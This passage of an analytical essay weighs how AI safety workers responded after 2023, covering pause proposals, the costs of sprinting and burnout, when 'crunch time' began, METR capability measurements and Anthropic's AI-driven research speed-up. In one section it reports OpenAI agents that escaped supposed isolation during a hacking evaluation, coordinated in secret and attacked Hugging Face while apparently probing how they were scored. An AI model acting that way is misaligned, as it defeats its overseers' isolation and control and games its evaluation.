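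Anthropic imposed a wait of only 14 days on itself, which it might lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). That is between a seventh and a quarter of the wait Amodei wanted the law to require. In early 2025, one of Lintz's readers had suggested a much longer wait, in which the first company to build an AI that could improve itself would share it with the other leading companies, and all of them would spend a year using it for alignment instead. Another reader answered that this relied on the organisations that had done most to increase the danger, and preferred to lobby governments to shut them down or nationalise them.

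Amodei still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believed companies could build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi wanted him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if it covered every relevant country. If so, the disagreement is about China and enforcement. If not, it is about whether Anthropic can build such AI safely, and Zvi found little argument in Amodei's essay that it can.

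Zvi also reported that the companies had given evaluators less access than they had promised, partly to protect their own intellectual property. He supported the proposed tests and audits but doubted that they would have any force. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wanted to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. He and Senator Bernie Sanders already had a bill to do so.

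### Whether 2023 failed or prepared the ground

These events can easily be read as proof that the first warnings failed. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked for shared rules, outside auditors and enough time to set them up. More than three years later, Amodei was asking for much the same things. Others had repeated the demand in between, including the signatories of an October 2025 public statement, which called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public supported it.

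Amodei did not credit earlier campaigns with changing his mind. He wrote that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because researchers could not learn much about alignment from the weak models of the time. He compared studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, the pause letter called for the wrong thing, and a more forceful campaign for a pause would have been no better.

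But the institute also wanted companies and experts to spend the six months writing safety rules and arranging audits, work that depended less on powerful models than alignment research did. Anthropic published its first safety rules that September, when, as it later recalled, language models were "essentially chat interfaces". Amodei's objection, though good against a pause for alignment research in 2023, is weak against a pause to prepare for later models.

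The argument that the 2023 response was useful preparation depends on work that people used in 2026. Amodei named METR, which had spent three years learning how to test models, as a possible evaluator. The safety frameworks gave several legislatures something to copy. Research on pausing had also become more specific. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper written after the pause letter, proposed that companies stop together when tests revealed dangerous capabilities. Earlier calls for a moratorium had not tied a pause to test results. The paper cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent thought companies should pause in such a case. Amodei's proposal to block models that cross capability thresholds without matching safety improvements relies on the same idea.

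Most of this came from people who had changed what they worked on, and much less came from the campaign for an immediate halt. Tegmark had hoped the campaign would make the subject respectable, and it may have made it easier for employees to sign their letter. But the Hugging Face attack and the speed of AI research also gave them strong reasons to sign, and nobody has shown that they would have stayed silent without the campaign.

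The institute had wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, but some of the necessary preparation was still missing in 2026. In July of that year, employees of the companies wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow frontier AI development deliberately. Researchers could have done much of this work without a company's permission, for example by designing ways to check from outside whether a data centre is training a large model. MIRI had set up a group for technical research on governance, but the whole policy side of the field had only about 500 people in 2025, and most of them worked on other things. Although the community was too small to stop the race, it could have put more people on this work.

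## The view that a steady pace was right whatever the timing

People can disagree about whether the 2023 response came too early or was too small and still agree that nobody should have worked at a pace they couldn't keep up. Anna Salamon, Holly Elmore and Elias Schmied have argued for a steady pace. Salamon thinks people rarely know enough about reducing AI risk to make a sprint worthwhile. Elmore thinks a constant sense of urgency makes people drop slow projects that would have worked. Schmied thinks intense effort makes people worse at noticing that they are doing harm.

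None of them objects to pivots. Few people reported working longer hours in 2023, so most of this criticism applies to only a small part of the documented response. Elmore's criticism is broader because it also covers people who worked ordinary hours in a state of permanent alarm.

### Borrowing from the future

By July 2022, several people had told Salamon that they were putting parts of their normal lives on hold because AI risk was an emergency. Salamon (2022), in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, asked when that makes sense. She described doing so as borrowing from the future. People can get more done for a while by skipping sleep, meals and exercise, running up credit card debt or calling in favours from friends, but this leaves them worse off later.

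Her first principle is that the length of the emergency matters. Someone with five hours to solve a problem may be right to skip sleep, but someone with a year will get more done by sleeping normally tonight. The second is that how well people know what to do also matters. A person who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage may sensibly take on long hours in a mind-numbing job, because they know the money will solve the problem. Someone who doesn't know what would help should protect their general abilities, which are more likely to be useful than whatever they could gain by depleting them.

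Salamon said she would not be too surprised if the greatest danger from AI came within a couple of years, or after more than thirty. She based her advice mainly on the second principle. She thought nobody had an accurate map of how to make AI safe. She also thought most people burning themselves out on a particular plan might do at least as much good, even over five years, by building general abilities. These included scientific and engineering skill, honesty, deep friendships and practice at finishing projects in groups.

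By Salamon's reasoning, shorter timelines alone would not have changed her advice much. ChatGPT and GPT-4 persuaded many people that they had less time, but neither release provided a way to control a more powerful system. On the same reasoning, only a different kind of news would have justified a sprint in 2023, such as news that a government was ready to pay for a testing team and needed one designed by the summer.

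Readers questioned whether ordinary life is as useful as Salamon implied. One complained that she had not explained how an hour spent on Egyptology or repairing motorcycles could do more for the future than an hour spent thinking about AI risk. Ben Pace of Lightcone thought people spend much of their free time enjoying themselves and raising their social status, without building any abilities. If he is right, people may lose less by sprinting than Salamon feared, since some of the extra hours would replace time spent watching YouTube. Rob Bensinger, who liked the post, thought many people needed to hear nearly the opposite, that they asked too little of themselves and were not as fragile as they believed.

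Salamon answered Bensinger partly from her own experience. In about 2016 she badly wanted a child, but put it off because of short timelines and the work she could do on AI safety. She consulted everyone near her who might understand the psychology, and a few years later they mostly agreed that the decision seemed to have worked. But she had slid into what she called "a sort of bleached out depression", in which she found it hard to care about anything and easy to go through the motions of trying. Her story can't show how common this is, but it suggests that a sacrifice can seriously harm someone without their noticing for years.

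The most direct defence of risking burnout came from a commenter, Buck. He thought some people were worth hiring if they could work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they worked 35. If many more people were going to join the field later, work done now would be worth more than work done then. Such a person might do the most good by attempting the 60 hours, even at the risk of burning out and leaving alignment permanently. He stressed that he was very unsure of this.

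Salamon agreed that he would be right if AI safety depended on one engineering project that would last a year or two. She thought the field was too confused for that, and needed people alert enough to notice when a project had stopped making sense. She had made a similar bet in 2009, when she told herself that she needed to work hard for only five years, or perhaps ten, because after that she would be a negligible part of the effort. Thirteen years later, she still didn't think her part was negligible.

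### Urgency and seriousness

Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, writes about people who try to keep the danger in mind at all times and refuse to live normally while it exists, as if their strain were holding the danger back. She used to feel the same pull, and thinks colleagues encourage it because they mistake urgency for seriousness.

In her experience, it makes people worse campaigners. Volunteers often grow frustrated with protests, which start small and need many people to cooperate. They would rather make a post or video that might go viral, because one person can do that in a few days. She expects this to achieve very little on average. Some have told her that she isn't taking the problem seriously, because her strategy would take about three to six years, with some benefits along the way. She suspects people keep repeating that only three years are left because it gives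 them an end date, after which they will have either won or died. She wants them to prepare instead for a long campaign in which each person does a small part and still has a good life.

Elmore (2024), in *Cutting AI Safety down to size*, wrote that a 5 per cent chance of extinction or catastrophe was more than enough reason to try to get AI development paused, so her case for acting doesn't depend on certainty that disaster is near. She also wrote that thinking about AI capabilities every day makes it easy to become steadily more frightened, and that this had happened to her.

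Sarah, who writes the newsletter Longer Ramblings, argues that people trying to reduce AI risk should work as though the world will soon change completely, but should not run their private lives that way. Someone who believes very little time is left sees every opportunity as one of the last, and may spend money they later miss or overlook a choice whose benefits take years to appear. She admits that her solution is a form of denial, and that it suits her partly because she has never wanted to live fast.

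Elmore has seen many volunteers come and go, so her account deserves some weight. But she has a reason to value patience, because an organiser needs people who keep turning up. And in her own movement, Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in a hurry in 2023 and it has lasted, so urgency doesn't always leave people moving from project to project.

### Effort and judgment

Schmied's *A simple argument for trying less hard* (2026) makes a case that would apply even to someone who could never burn out. He argues that people working on AI safety can't be sure whether they are doing good or harm, so they have to watch their own judgment carefully. But trying hard distorts that judgment, because people start to read the evidence in favour of what they are already doing and have less room to question it. He concludes that, other things being equal, they should try less hard.

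He lists many ways the work could do harm. Regulation could be badly designed, activists could turn people against the cause, and safety research could help companies build more capable models. He notes that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He is sceptical of several items on his list, but doesn't think they can be ignored. He quotes Karnofsky, who doubts that people in this field can be even 51 per cent confident that they are doing more good than harm.

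Schmied gives no numbers for the effect of effort on judgment, but an invented example illustrates his argument. Suppose each unit of work does one unit of good if the plan behind it is sound, and one unit of harm if it isn't. A researcher who does one unit of work on a plan with a 60 per cent chance of being sound does 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 units of good on average. If she sprints, she does 30 per cent more work, but the strain lowers her chance of choosing a sound plan to 55 per cent. Her average then falls to 1.3 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.13 units of good.

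An aid worker whose plan has a 95 per cent chance of being sound could lose the same five points and still gain from a sprint, since her average would rise from 0.9 to 1.04. If the researcher's chance were Karnofsky's 51 per cent, losing a quarter of a percentage point would cancel out the gain from working harder. This is why Schmied thinks the argument applies much more strongly to people trying to shape the long-term future than to people working on global health.

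All of this depends on the claim that effort distorts judgment, but Schmied cites no study to support it. He says only, in a footnote, that it is well known in psychology, and adds that the AI model Opus 4.8 wrote the sentence. He also suggests that people find it very hard to tell what they want from what they believe, though one reader replied that he had no such difficulty. Another pointed out that examining your own judgment is also a way of trying hard, so Schmied's real objection is to rushing in a direction chosen in advance.

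Conjecture's admission that exhaustion had hidden its lack of progress gives this view some support from within the field, though its staff did not conclude that they should work less. Schmied acknowledges that there may be stronger arguments for trying even harder, and says he doesn't know how hard people in the field are trying.

### Good plans, brief openings and short timelines

Some people do know what to do. Salamon accepted that some of those she saw burning out had a better plan than most, which made their sacrifice more plausible, though she had doubts even about them. Beth Barnes's team at ARC, for example, knew what it wanted to test in GPT-4 before the model's release. A few weeks of long hours then would have met both of Salamon's conditions, whether or not the team worked them.

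Other opportunities are too brief for a normal timetable. davekasten told LessWrong readers in *davekasten's shortform* that the White House was taking public comments on its planned AI Action Plan until midnight that Saturday, and that officials would read them. Staying up late to write one means losing a night's sleep, which Salamon's first principle allows. An opening that lasts months is harder to judge. Britain's taskforce turned towards safety within about two months in 2023, but the people best placed to help had spent the previous year preparing, which they could have done at normal hours.

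A reader objected, asking Elmore whether she wanted everyone to give up on the possibility that AI will become dangerous very soon. She replied by asking whether the people who focus on that possibility are really working on it, or just panicking and talking themselves out of anything that takes time. She argued that if nobody can do anything useful within three years, people should stop wasting effort trying and do things that take longer.

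Her answer depends on that "if". Suppose a campaigner thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that only three years remain, and her best slow plan needs six. A quick plan that works in either case is the better choice if it achieves more than 80 per cent as much as the slow one would if completed. Elmore evidently thinks a viral video falls far short of that, and she is probably right, but helping to amend a bill that a legislature is about to vote on might not fall short. Her answer is therefore good advice for volunteers who have no good quick plan, but it isn't a reason for everyone to ignore short timelines.

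### What a sprint has to be worth

In an illustration with assumed values, a researcher normally produces 1 unit of work a month. If she sprints for six months at 1.3 units a month, she gains 6 × 0.3, or 1.8 units.

The sprint also adds a chance *p* that she burns out. If she does, she works at half her normal output for 12 months and loses 6 units. It adds a smaller chance *q* that she leaves the field, which loses five years of work, or 60 units. Someone else may take her place, so let *r* be the share of those 60 units that the field gets back. Finally, let *v* be the value of work done during the sprint compared with the same work done later. The sprint pays if

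1.8*v* > 6*p* + 60*q*(1 − *r*)

| Chance of burnout (*p*) | Chance of leaving (*q*) | Share replaced (*r*) | *v* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | – | 1.00 |
| 30% | 5% | 80% | 1.33 |
| 30% | 5% | 50% | 1.83 |
| 10% | 5% | 0 | 2.00 |
| 30% | 5% | 0 | 2.67 |
| 30% | 10% | 0 | 4.33 |

If nobody leaves, the sprint is worthwhile whenever work now is worth more than work later. With a 5 per cent chance of leaving and no replacement, work now must be worth more than 2.67 times as much as work later. Departures matter most because each one causes ten times as much loss as a case of burnout. In that example, burnout is six times as likely as leaving but accounts for only 1.8 of the 4.8 units of expected loss.

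Buck in effect argues that *v* is high and that the field loses little if the people he had in mind leave, since it wouldn't have hired them at normal hours. Eli Tyre, who advised people to rest even during crunch time, expected research to be more productive near the end, which would put *v* below 1 in 2023.

The formula favours sprints by assuming that the valuable period ends when the sprint does, so that she burns out when work is worth less. If the valuable period lasts 18 months, her year at half output falls inside it, and the loss is also multiplied by *v*. At a 30 per cent chance of burnout, the expected loss then cancels the gain, and with any added chance of leaving, the sprint produces a net loss however large *v* is. A researcher who started sprinting when GPT-4 came out and burned out six months later would have been at half output during the Bletchley summit. The calculation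 illustrates Salamon's first principle. A sprint has to be short compared with the emergency's remaining length only if the emergency will outlast it, and in 2023 nobody knew whether it would.

### How much long hours produce

The assumed 30 per cent rise in output may be too high. The economist John Pencavel studied 122 weekly records of hours and output from a British munitions factory, mostly from 1916. *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?*, from soon.works, reports that he found output rose in proportion to hours in weeks under 49 hours. Above that, a 1 per cent increase in hours went with only about 0.17 per cent more output, which is hard to distinguish from no increase.

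Pencavel estimated that output peaked at about 63 hours a week and was roughly the same at 70 hours as at 56. Working on Sundays reduced the week's output by about a tenth when total hours stayed the same. Workers produced slightly more in 48 hours over six days than in 70 hours over seven.

Like people who believe in crunch time, these workers had strong reasons to push through fatigue. They were working in a national emergency, and most earned more if they produced more. The records also leave out anyone who was off sick, so they probably understate the effects of long hours.

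If these figures applied to research, someone who went from 40 hours a week to 52 would produce about 24 per cent more, and *v* would have to exceed about 3.4 instead of 2.67. Someone who went from 50 hours to 65 would produce only about 5 per cent more, and *v* would have to exceed 17. A different curve that Pencavel fitted to the same records puts the second person's gain nearer 12 per cent and the threshold for *v* nearer 7. On either curve, a sprint makes least sense for people who were already working long hours, and they were the most likely to attempt one.

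A long week may also reduce what people can do afterwards, and a six-month sprint would involve 26 of them in a row. In *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, Pencavel (2016) examined output in adjacent weeks, hypothesising that a long week tires workers and leaves them too little time to recover before the next.

soon.works also describes a 2017 study by Collewet and Sauermann that is more favourable to long hours. Call-centre agents who worked 1 per cent longer in a day handled about 0.9 per cent more calls, and the study found no point at which the gain dropped off. But the agents worked part-time, so the study is weak evidence about 60-hour weeks. Neither study assigned hours at random, so something else could explain part of both results. Salamon most wanted to protect the ability to notice that a project has stopped making sense, and neither making shells nor answering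 calls tests that ability.

### How long burnout lasts and who leaves

The assumption that a burnt-out person works at half output for a year is largely a guess. The review *How does burnout affect physician productivity?* found studies of sick leave, ability to work and plans to change jobs, but these don't measure how much a burnt-out person produces.

Better evidence on recovery comes from Sweden, where doctors can diagnose exhaustion disorder, roughly the clinical equivalent of burnout. *Course of mental symptoms in patients with stress-related exhaustion* reports that a third of patients still had severe symptoms after 18 months, despite intensive treatment at a specialist clinic. Glise, Wiegner and Jonsdottir (2020) followed 217 former patients for seven years in *Long-term follow-up of residual symptoms in patients treated for stress-related exhaustion*. According to the review *Exhaustion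 disorder*, 87 per cent of this group were no longer on sick leave after seven to ten years, but 73 per cent still coped less well with stress, and doctors judged that a third of those they examined were still clinically exhausted.

Eskilsson, Olsson and colleagues (2024), in *Symptoms, work situation and work functioning 10 years after rehabilitation*, questioned 107 former patients a decade after treatment. Their average burnout score had fallen a good deal by one year after treatment and hardly changed over the next nine. Of the 89 who were working or studying, 73 per cent had moved to a different workplace and nearly a third had cut their hours. Some lacked the energy for full-time work, while others now had different priorities.

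A year is therefore too short for severe cases. If a third of burnt-out researchers also cut their hours by a quarter for the four years after their bad year, the average loss rises from 6 units to 10. In the example with a 5 per cent chance of leaving, *v* would then have to exceed 3.33.

However, most people who report burnout in surveys are less ill than the Swedish patients, who were sick enough to need a specialist clinic. In *Characterization of Nonphysician Health Care Workers' Burnout*, which covers about 26,000 American health workers, 10.5 per cent of those with burnout reduced their working hours within two years, compared with 6.7 per cent of the others. The original 6 units may be too many for someone with ordinary burnout.

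The chance of leaving matters more, and doctors are the best available comparison. Hamidi, Bohman and colleagues surveyed 472 physicians at Stanford in 2013 and checked two years later who was still there (*Estimating institutional physician turnover attributable to self-reported burnout*, 2018). Of those who had reported burnout, 21 per cent had left, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. If burnout caused the difference, it made 11 in every 100 burnt-out doctors leave. A sprint that burns out 30 per cent of people would then make about 3.3 per cent leave, and *v* would have to exceed 2.1. That is probably still too high, because a doctor who leaves Stanford usually remains a doctor, just as Jan Leike went on working on alignment after he left OpenAI.

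Hamidi and colleagues also found that long hours alone did not predict who would leave. About 14 per cent of the physicians who worked at least 64 hours a week left, as did about 15 per cent of those who worked 40 or fewer. This supports the case for sprints, since people who can work long hours without burning out may be no more likely to quit. But it also means that normal hours won't necessarily protect anyone, as the programme manager at Constellation suggested.

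The Stanford results are also a reason not to read too much into surveys of people's plans. Burnout raised the share of physicians who intended to leave by 3.7 times as much as it raised the share who actually left. The finding that 45 per cent of Clearer Thinking's respondents had considered cutting back or leaving is therefore weak evidence of how many will leave.

Some people are harder for the field to replace than others. By late 2023, AI safety training programmes had more good applicants than places but were short of supervisors. Another newcomer could therefore fill much of the gap left by one who burned out and quit, but when a supervisor left, the field lost both her work and some of the training she would have given. The 60 units also leave out any improvement people make at their jobs, so they understate the loss of a newcomer who would have become a supervisor.

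A pivot at normal hours avoids most of these drawbacks. Suppose the same researcher spends six months learning AI policy at half her usual output, losing 3 units. If her new work is then worth 10 per cent more than her old work, she makes up the loss in another 30 months, or by April 2026 if she began in April 2023. She would still face the ordinary strains of the field, and might struggle to find a permanent job. But her gains arrive later, when a sprinter may be recovering, and the pivot can be worthwhile even if work in 2023 was worth no more than work in 2026.

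## When the critical period falls, and what would settle it

Much of the disagreement about 2023 is about when the critical period began. If it had begun by then, the people who raised the alarm were on time, and critics can mainly complain that too few people did so. If it began in 2025 or 2026, anyone who worked at full speed in 2023 used up their energy two or three years early. There may also be no clear starting date, because AI became more capable at a fairly steady rate and the stakes rose with it.

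### Three announcements of crunch time

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute made the first well-known announcement that the critical period had arrived, when it told OpenAI that the time had come for outside review and slower growth in computing power. Alex Lintz made another in January 2025, writing in *The Game Board has been Flipped* that nearly everyone he knew of who had expected a long wait for artificial general intelligence now expected it in less than five years, and that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had both predicted it within three. In the spring of 2026, Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, republished an interview with Ajeya Cotra under the title "It's Crunch Time" and added that crunch time was "arguably here now".

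Cotra had been more cautious. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her for 80,000 Hours on 20 October 2025, summarised her as arguing that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI automates AI research, may be approaching. She expected that in the early 2030s AI would beat the best human experts at every task they can do from a computer. Labenz wrote months later, after Anthropic had announced its model Mythos.

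| Date | Who | Claim | METR's 50% time horizon for a leading model of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | "That point is now" | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4) |
| January 2025 | Lintz | A good chance that crunch time is beginning | About 1 hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the next month) |
| Spring 2026 | Labenz | Crunch time is arguably here | At least 16 hours (an early Claude Mythos Preview) |

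The three meant different things by a critical period. The institute was talking about decisions over the next training runs, Lintz about how few years were left, and Labenz about AI that speeds up AI research. Lintz also gave only a probability, which an uneventful 2025 could not have refuted.

Steady growth would produce repeated announcements too. When something keeps doubling, each doubling adds more than all the earlier ones combined, as 16 is more than 1 + 2 + 4 + 8. Someone who judges by AI's recent progress will conclude in almost any year that the serious part has just begun. This fits the idea of a slope with no clear start, and it may explain some of the rising fear that led Valentine to propose January 2028 as a date for reconsidering.

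### Cotra's criterion

Labenz describes Cotra's crunch time as a potentially short window in which AI can dramatically speed up AI research but is not yet totally beyond human control. This definition is more useful than most because people can try to measure both conditions.

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra explained why she cares about this window. Once AI can do most AI research, companies will by default use it to build better AI, and might reach uncontrollable superintelligence in about 12 months. But the same AI could also work on alignment, cyber defence and protection against engineered diseases. She wants society to move as much of that labour as possible to protective work, and would prefer to stretch the 12 months to ten years or more.

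Her plan works only if the window lasts at least six months to a year and people notice it coming. It fails if AI goes from useful to superintelligent within days or weeks. It also fails if AI becomes extremely good at AI research while remaining poor at everything else, since people would have a warning but no useful labour to redirect.

Spring 2023 does not meet the criterion, because AI was not dramatically speeding up AI research. GPT-4 could complete half of the software tasks that took a skilled person 3.5 minutes. Even in October 2025, the best experiment Cotra could cite was a METR trial in which software developers worked more slowly when allowed to use AI. She didn't expect that result to last. If later measurements at Anthropic are correct and progress sped up from October 2025, Lintz's announcement also came too early by this standard.

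However, Cotra's criterion covers only the point when AI's own labour becomes decisive, and people may face important decisions at other times. By rosehadshar's broader definition, 2023 could have been crunch time for a British official deciding what the new taskforce should do, but an ordinary year for an alignment researcher waiting for a model worth experimenting on.

### How far the time horizons can be trusted

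The increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is about 270-fold, or eight doublings in three years. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using that spring, so the figure for Mythos Preview is a lower limit. In March 2026, METR also corrected its method, which cut recent models' values by up to 20 per cent.

The early doublings may have been easier than the later ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human working time. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. About three of the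 eight doublings since GPT-4 fall in that easy range. GPT-4's horizon is also less certain because it falls in this range, where a slightly better or worse model would have received a very different horizon.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, also questioned METR's practice of treating the average time of successful human attempts as exact, though some tasks had few attempts and others had no successful ones. Allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, so a 16-hour horizon could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

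None of these corrections would show that GPT-4 could conduct research. They matter more for 2026, when people used the horizons to argue that AI was close to replacing researchers.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that abilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

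Cotra had worried about this kind of imbalance. Developers can train AI on code because a computer can check whether the code works, but there is no such check for a choice of research direction or a compromise between governments. In a crunch time that began in 2026, AI may therefore help less with protective work than she hoped, leaving more of it to people.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks have misled forecasters altogether because they favour tasks with clear right answers. He used data from inside OpenAI and Google. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly than forecasters had predicted, and the gap was widening. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had published less detail. The strongest evidence that AI is speeding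 up AI research comes from Anthropic, so that evidence and Naam's findings could both be right.

### AI research inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish their own figures. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though it used its own models to rate this. It had earlier said that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

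METR's study of Anthropic is more independent. Its researchers spent 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If "most" means just over half, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.45 times the old one.

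In METR's informal polls, staff with access to the best internal model guessed that it made them about 12 times as productive. Either they were overestimating, or most of the work they sped up had little effect on how quickly the models improved. METR's measured rate of progress deserves much more weight than these guesses.

Outsiders could hardly have seen the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself), Zvi points out that Anthropic's public models alone show one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate. The steeper trend appears when METR includes models that Anthropic has not released. In January 2023, rosehadshar had warned that such secrecy might keep people from recognising crunch time.

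Secrecy also limits what anyone can check. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to speed up too. He agreed that AI was accelerating the company's research but found it hard to say by how much.

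Cotra, who now works at METR, went further. Zvi quotes her as saying that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, it looked as though the company's "dramatic acceleration" threshold "has already been crossed". If she is right, late 2025 or 2026 is the first period to meet the research half of her criterion, at least at one company. That is roughly two and a half years or more after GPT-4's release.

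### The break-in at Hugging Face

The other half of the criterion is human control, and its best-known test came in July 2026. OpenAI was evaluating its agents' hacking abilities when the agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible, or move to contain them, until 20 July.

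METR investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them.

OpenAI lost control of these agents for days and then regained it. That fits a period in which AI is "not yet totally beyond human control". But the recovery is not very reassuring, because the agents were trying to understand a test and apparently were not trying to stay hidden permanently. Nothing comparable happened in 2023. Bing Chat's hostile messages that February alarmed people, but Microsoft could deal with them by limiting the length of conversations.

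### Forecasts that moved in both directions

Lintz noted that the Metaculus forecast for artificial general intelligence stood at about 2040 until early 2023, then fell to about 2033, and had reached 2030 by January 2025. The timing suggests that ChatGPT and GPT-4 contributed a lot to the first drop. But 2033 was still ten years away, so forecasters who had taken GPT-4 into account weren't predicting that the decisive moment had arrived.

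The forecast has since moved later. In July 2026, the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032. If that is the question Lintz meant, forecasters thought in mid-2026 that such a system was about six years away, compared with about five in January 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo also pushed his own estimate back by about a year in 2025.

A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute expects a much longer wait. In spring 2026, its median expert put artificial general intelligence at 2050 and its median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) at 2047, assuming it comes this century. The institute used a demanding definition, under which AI must beat 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It has also said recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

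Short-range forecasts of what AI can do have more often been too low. Cotra came third of more than 400 people in a forecasting competition about AI in 2025. But in March 2026 she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her January predictions about software engineering already looked much too conservative. Zvi reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose work Cotra had drawn on, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

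Forecasters were surprised by how quickly AI learned to do measurable tasks, but not all of them concluded that transformative AI was closer. Citing only Cotra's error, or only the Metaculus forecast, can make the community's reaction in 2023 look either far-sighted or hysterical.

### Work that has to start early

If crunch time, in Cotra's sense, began in October 2025, people who started a two-year project in the spring of 2023 were on time, even though they were working well before the critical period. Britain's taskforce, which needed 18 months to reach its first two tests of unreleased models, was also on time.

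Cotra gives an example from her own work. In late 2023, when few people were studying AI agents, she asked researchers to propose difficult, realistic benchmarks for them. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, awarded about $25 million in grants, including one for Cybench, a test of hacking ability that evaluators now use routinely. She also asked for other kinds of evidence, such as surveys and controlled trials of how much AI speeds up real work. Far fewer researchers applied, and she made only $2–3 million in grants. Three years later, people arguing over Naam's and METR's findings would have benefited from much more of this other evidence.

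Cotra advises people to do now what AI will be least able to do quickly during crunch time. Her examples include building factories and stockpiles of protective equipment, and making an idea such as a treaty between the United States and China familiar enough that politicians think of it when they need it. She expects making an idea that familiar to take years. That is the strongest argument for the public alarm of 2023, if the people who heard the alarm remembered the idea and didn't just get tired of hearing about it.

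Extra hours are different because people can't save them for later. The work done in them can last, but there was usually time to do it at a normal pace. Under the assumptions in the earlier sprint calculation, six months of intense work finishes a project less than two months sooner. A method for testing models that is ready in July 2025 instead of September is no more useful if nobody needs it until October. The exception is work with an outside deadline, such as preparing ministers for the summit at Bletchley.

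### Choosing without knowing the date

In 2023 nobody could have known when crunch time would begin, so people had to weigh how likely each date was against how much they could do if it began then. If the critical period came early, few people would be ready, so each person already trained could make a large difference. If it came late, the field would have time to grow and each person would matter less, but slow projects would have time to produce results.

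In a hypothetical example, a researcher chooses in 2023 between work that is useful immediately and a project that takes three years. If crunch time comes within two years, the quick work is worth 1 unit and the slow project nothing. If it comes later, the slow project is worth 1 unit and the quick work only 0.2, because others would have done most of it anyway. She should choose the quick work only if she thinks crunch time is more than about 44 per cent likely to come within two years.

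Lintz thought that even a 30 per cent chance that timelines were shorter than four years could justify making short timelines a top priority, and he wanted people to heavily discount any plan that needed several years. That advice was reasonable in January 2025 for someone with his timelines, but it would have been bad in March 2023 because it would have ruled out much of the work people used in 2026.

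Funders face a different choice from researchers because money can be saved. Open Philanthropy spent more than 80 per cent of its grant money on salaries, and Cotra thought it might one day do better to spend billions of dollars on AI labour during crunch time. Wiblin imagined a foundation's leaders hesitating for months to spend such a reserve, afraid of wasting $10 billion on a false start, and Cotra agreed that this could easily happen. Junior staff usually proposed grants and persuaded their managers one level at a time, which would not work for a billion-dollar decision, so a foundation would have to design a faster process beforehand.

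The best models might also not be for sale. Cotra expected companies to keep selling them, at least early in crunch time, because the leading companies were so closely matched. The unreleased models METR found at Anthropic are some evidence against this. But companies have always finished models before selling them, and a delay of a few months would be much less serious than one of years.

### Observations that would separate the views

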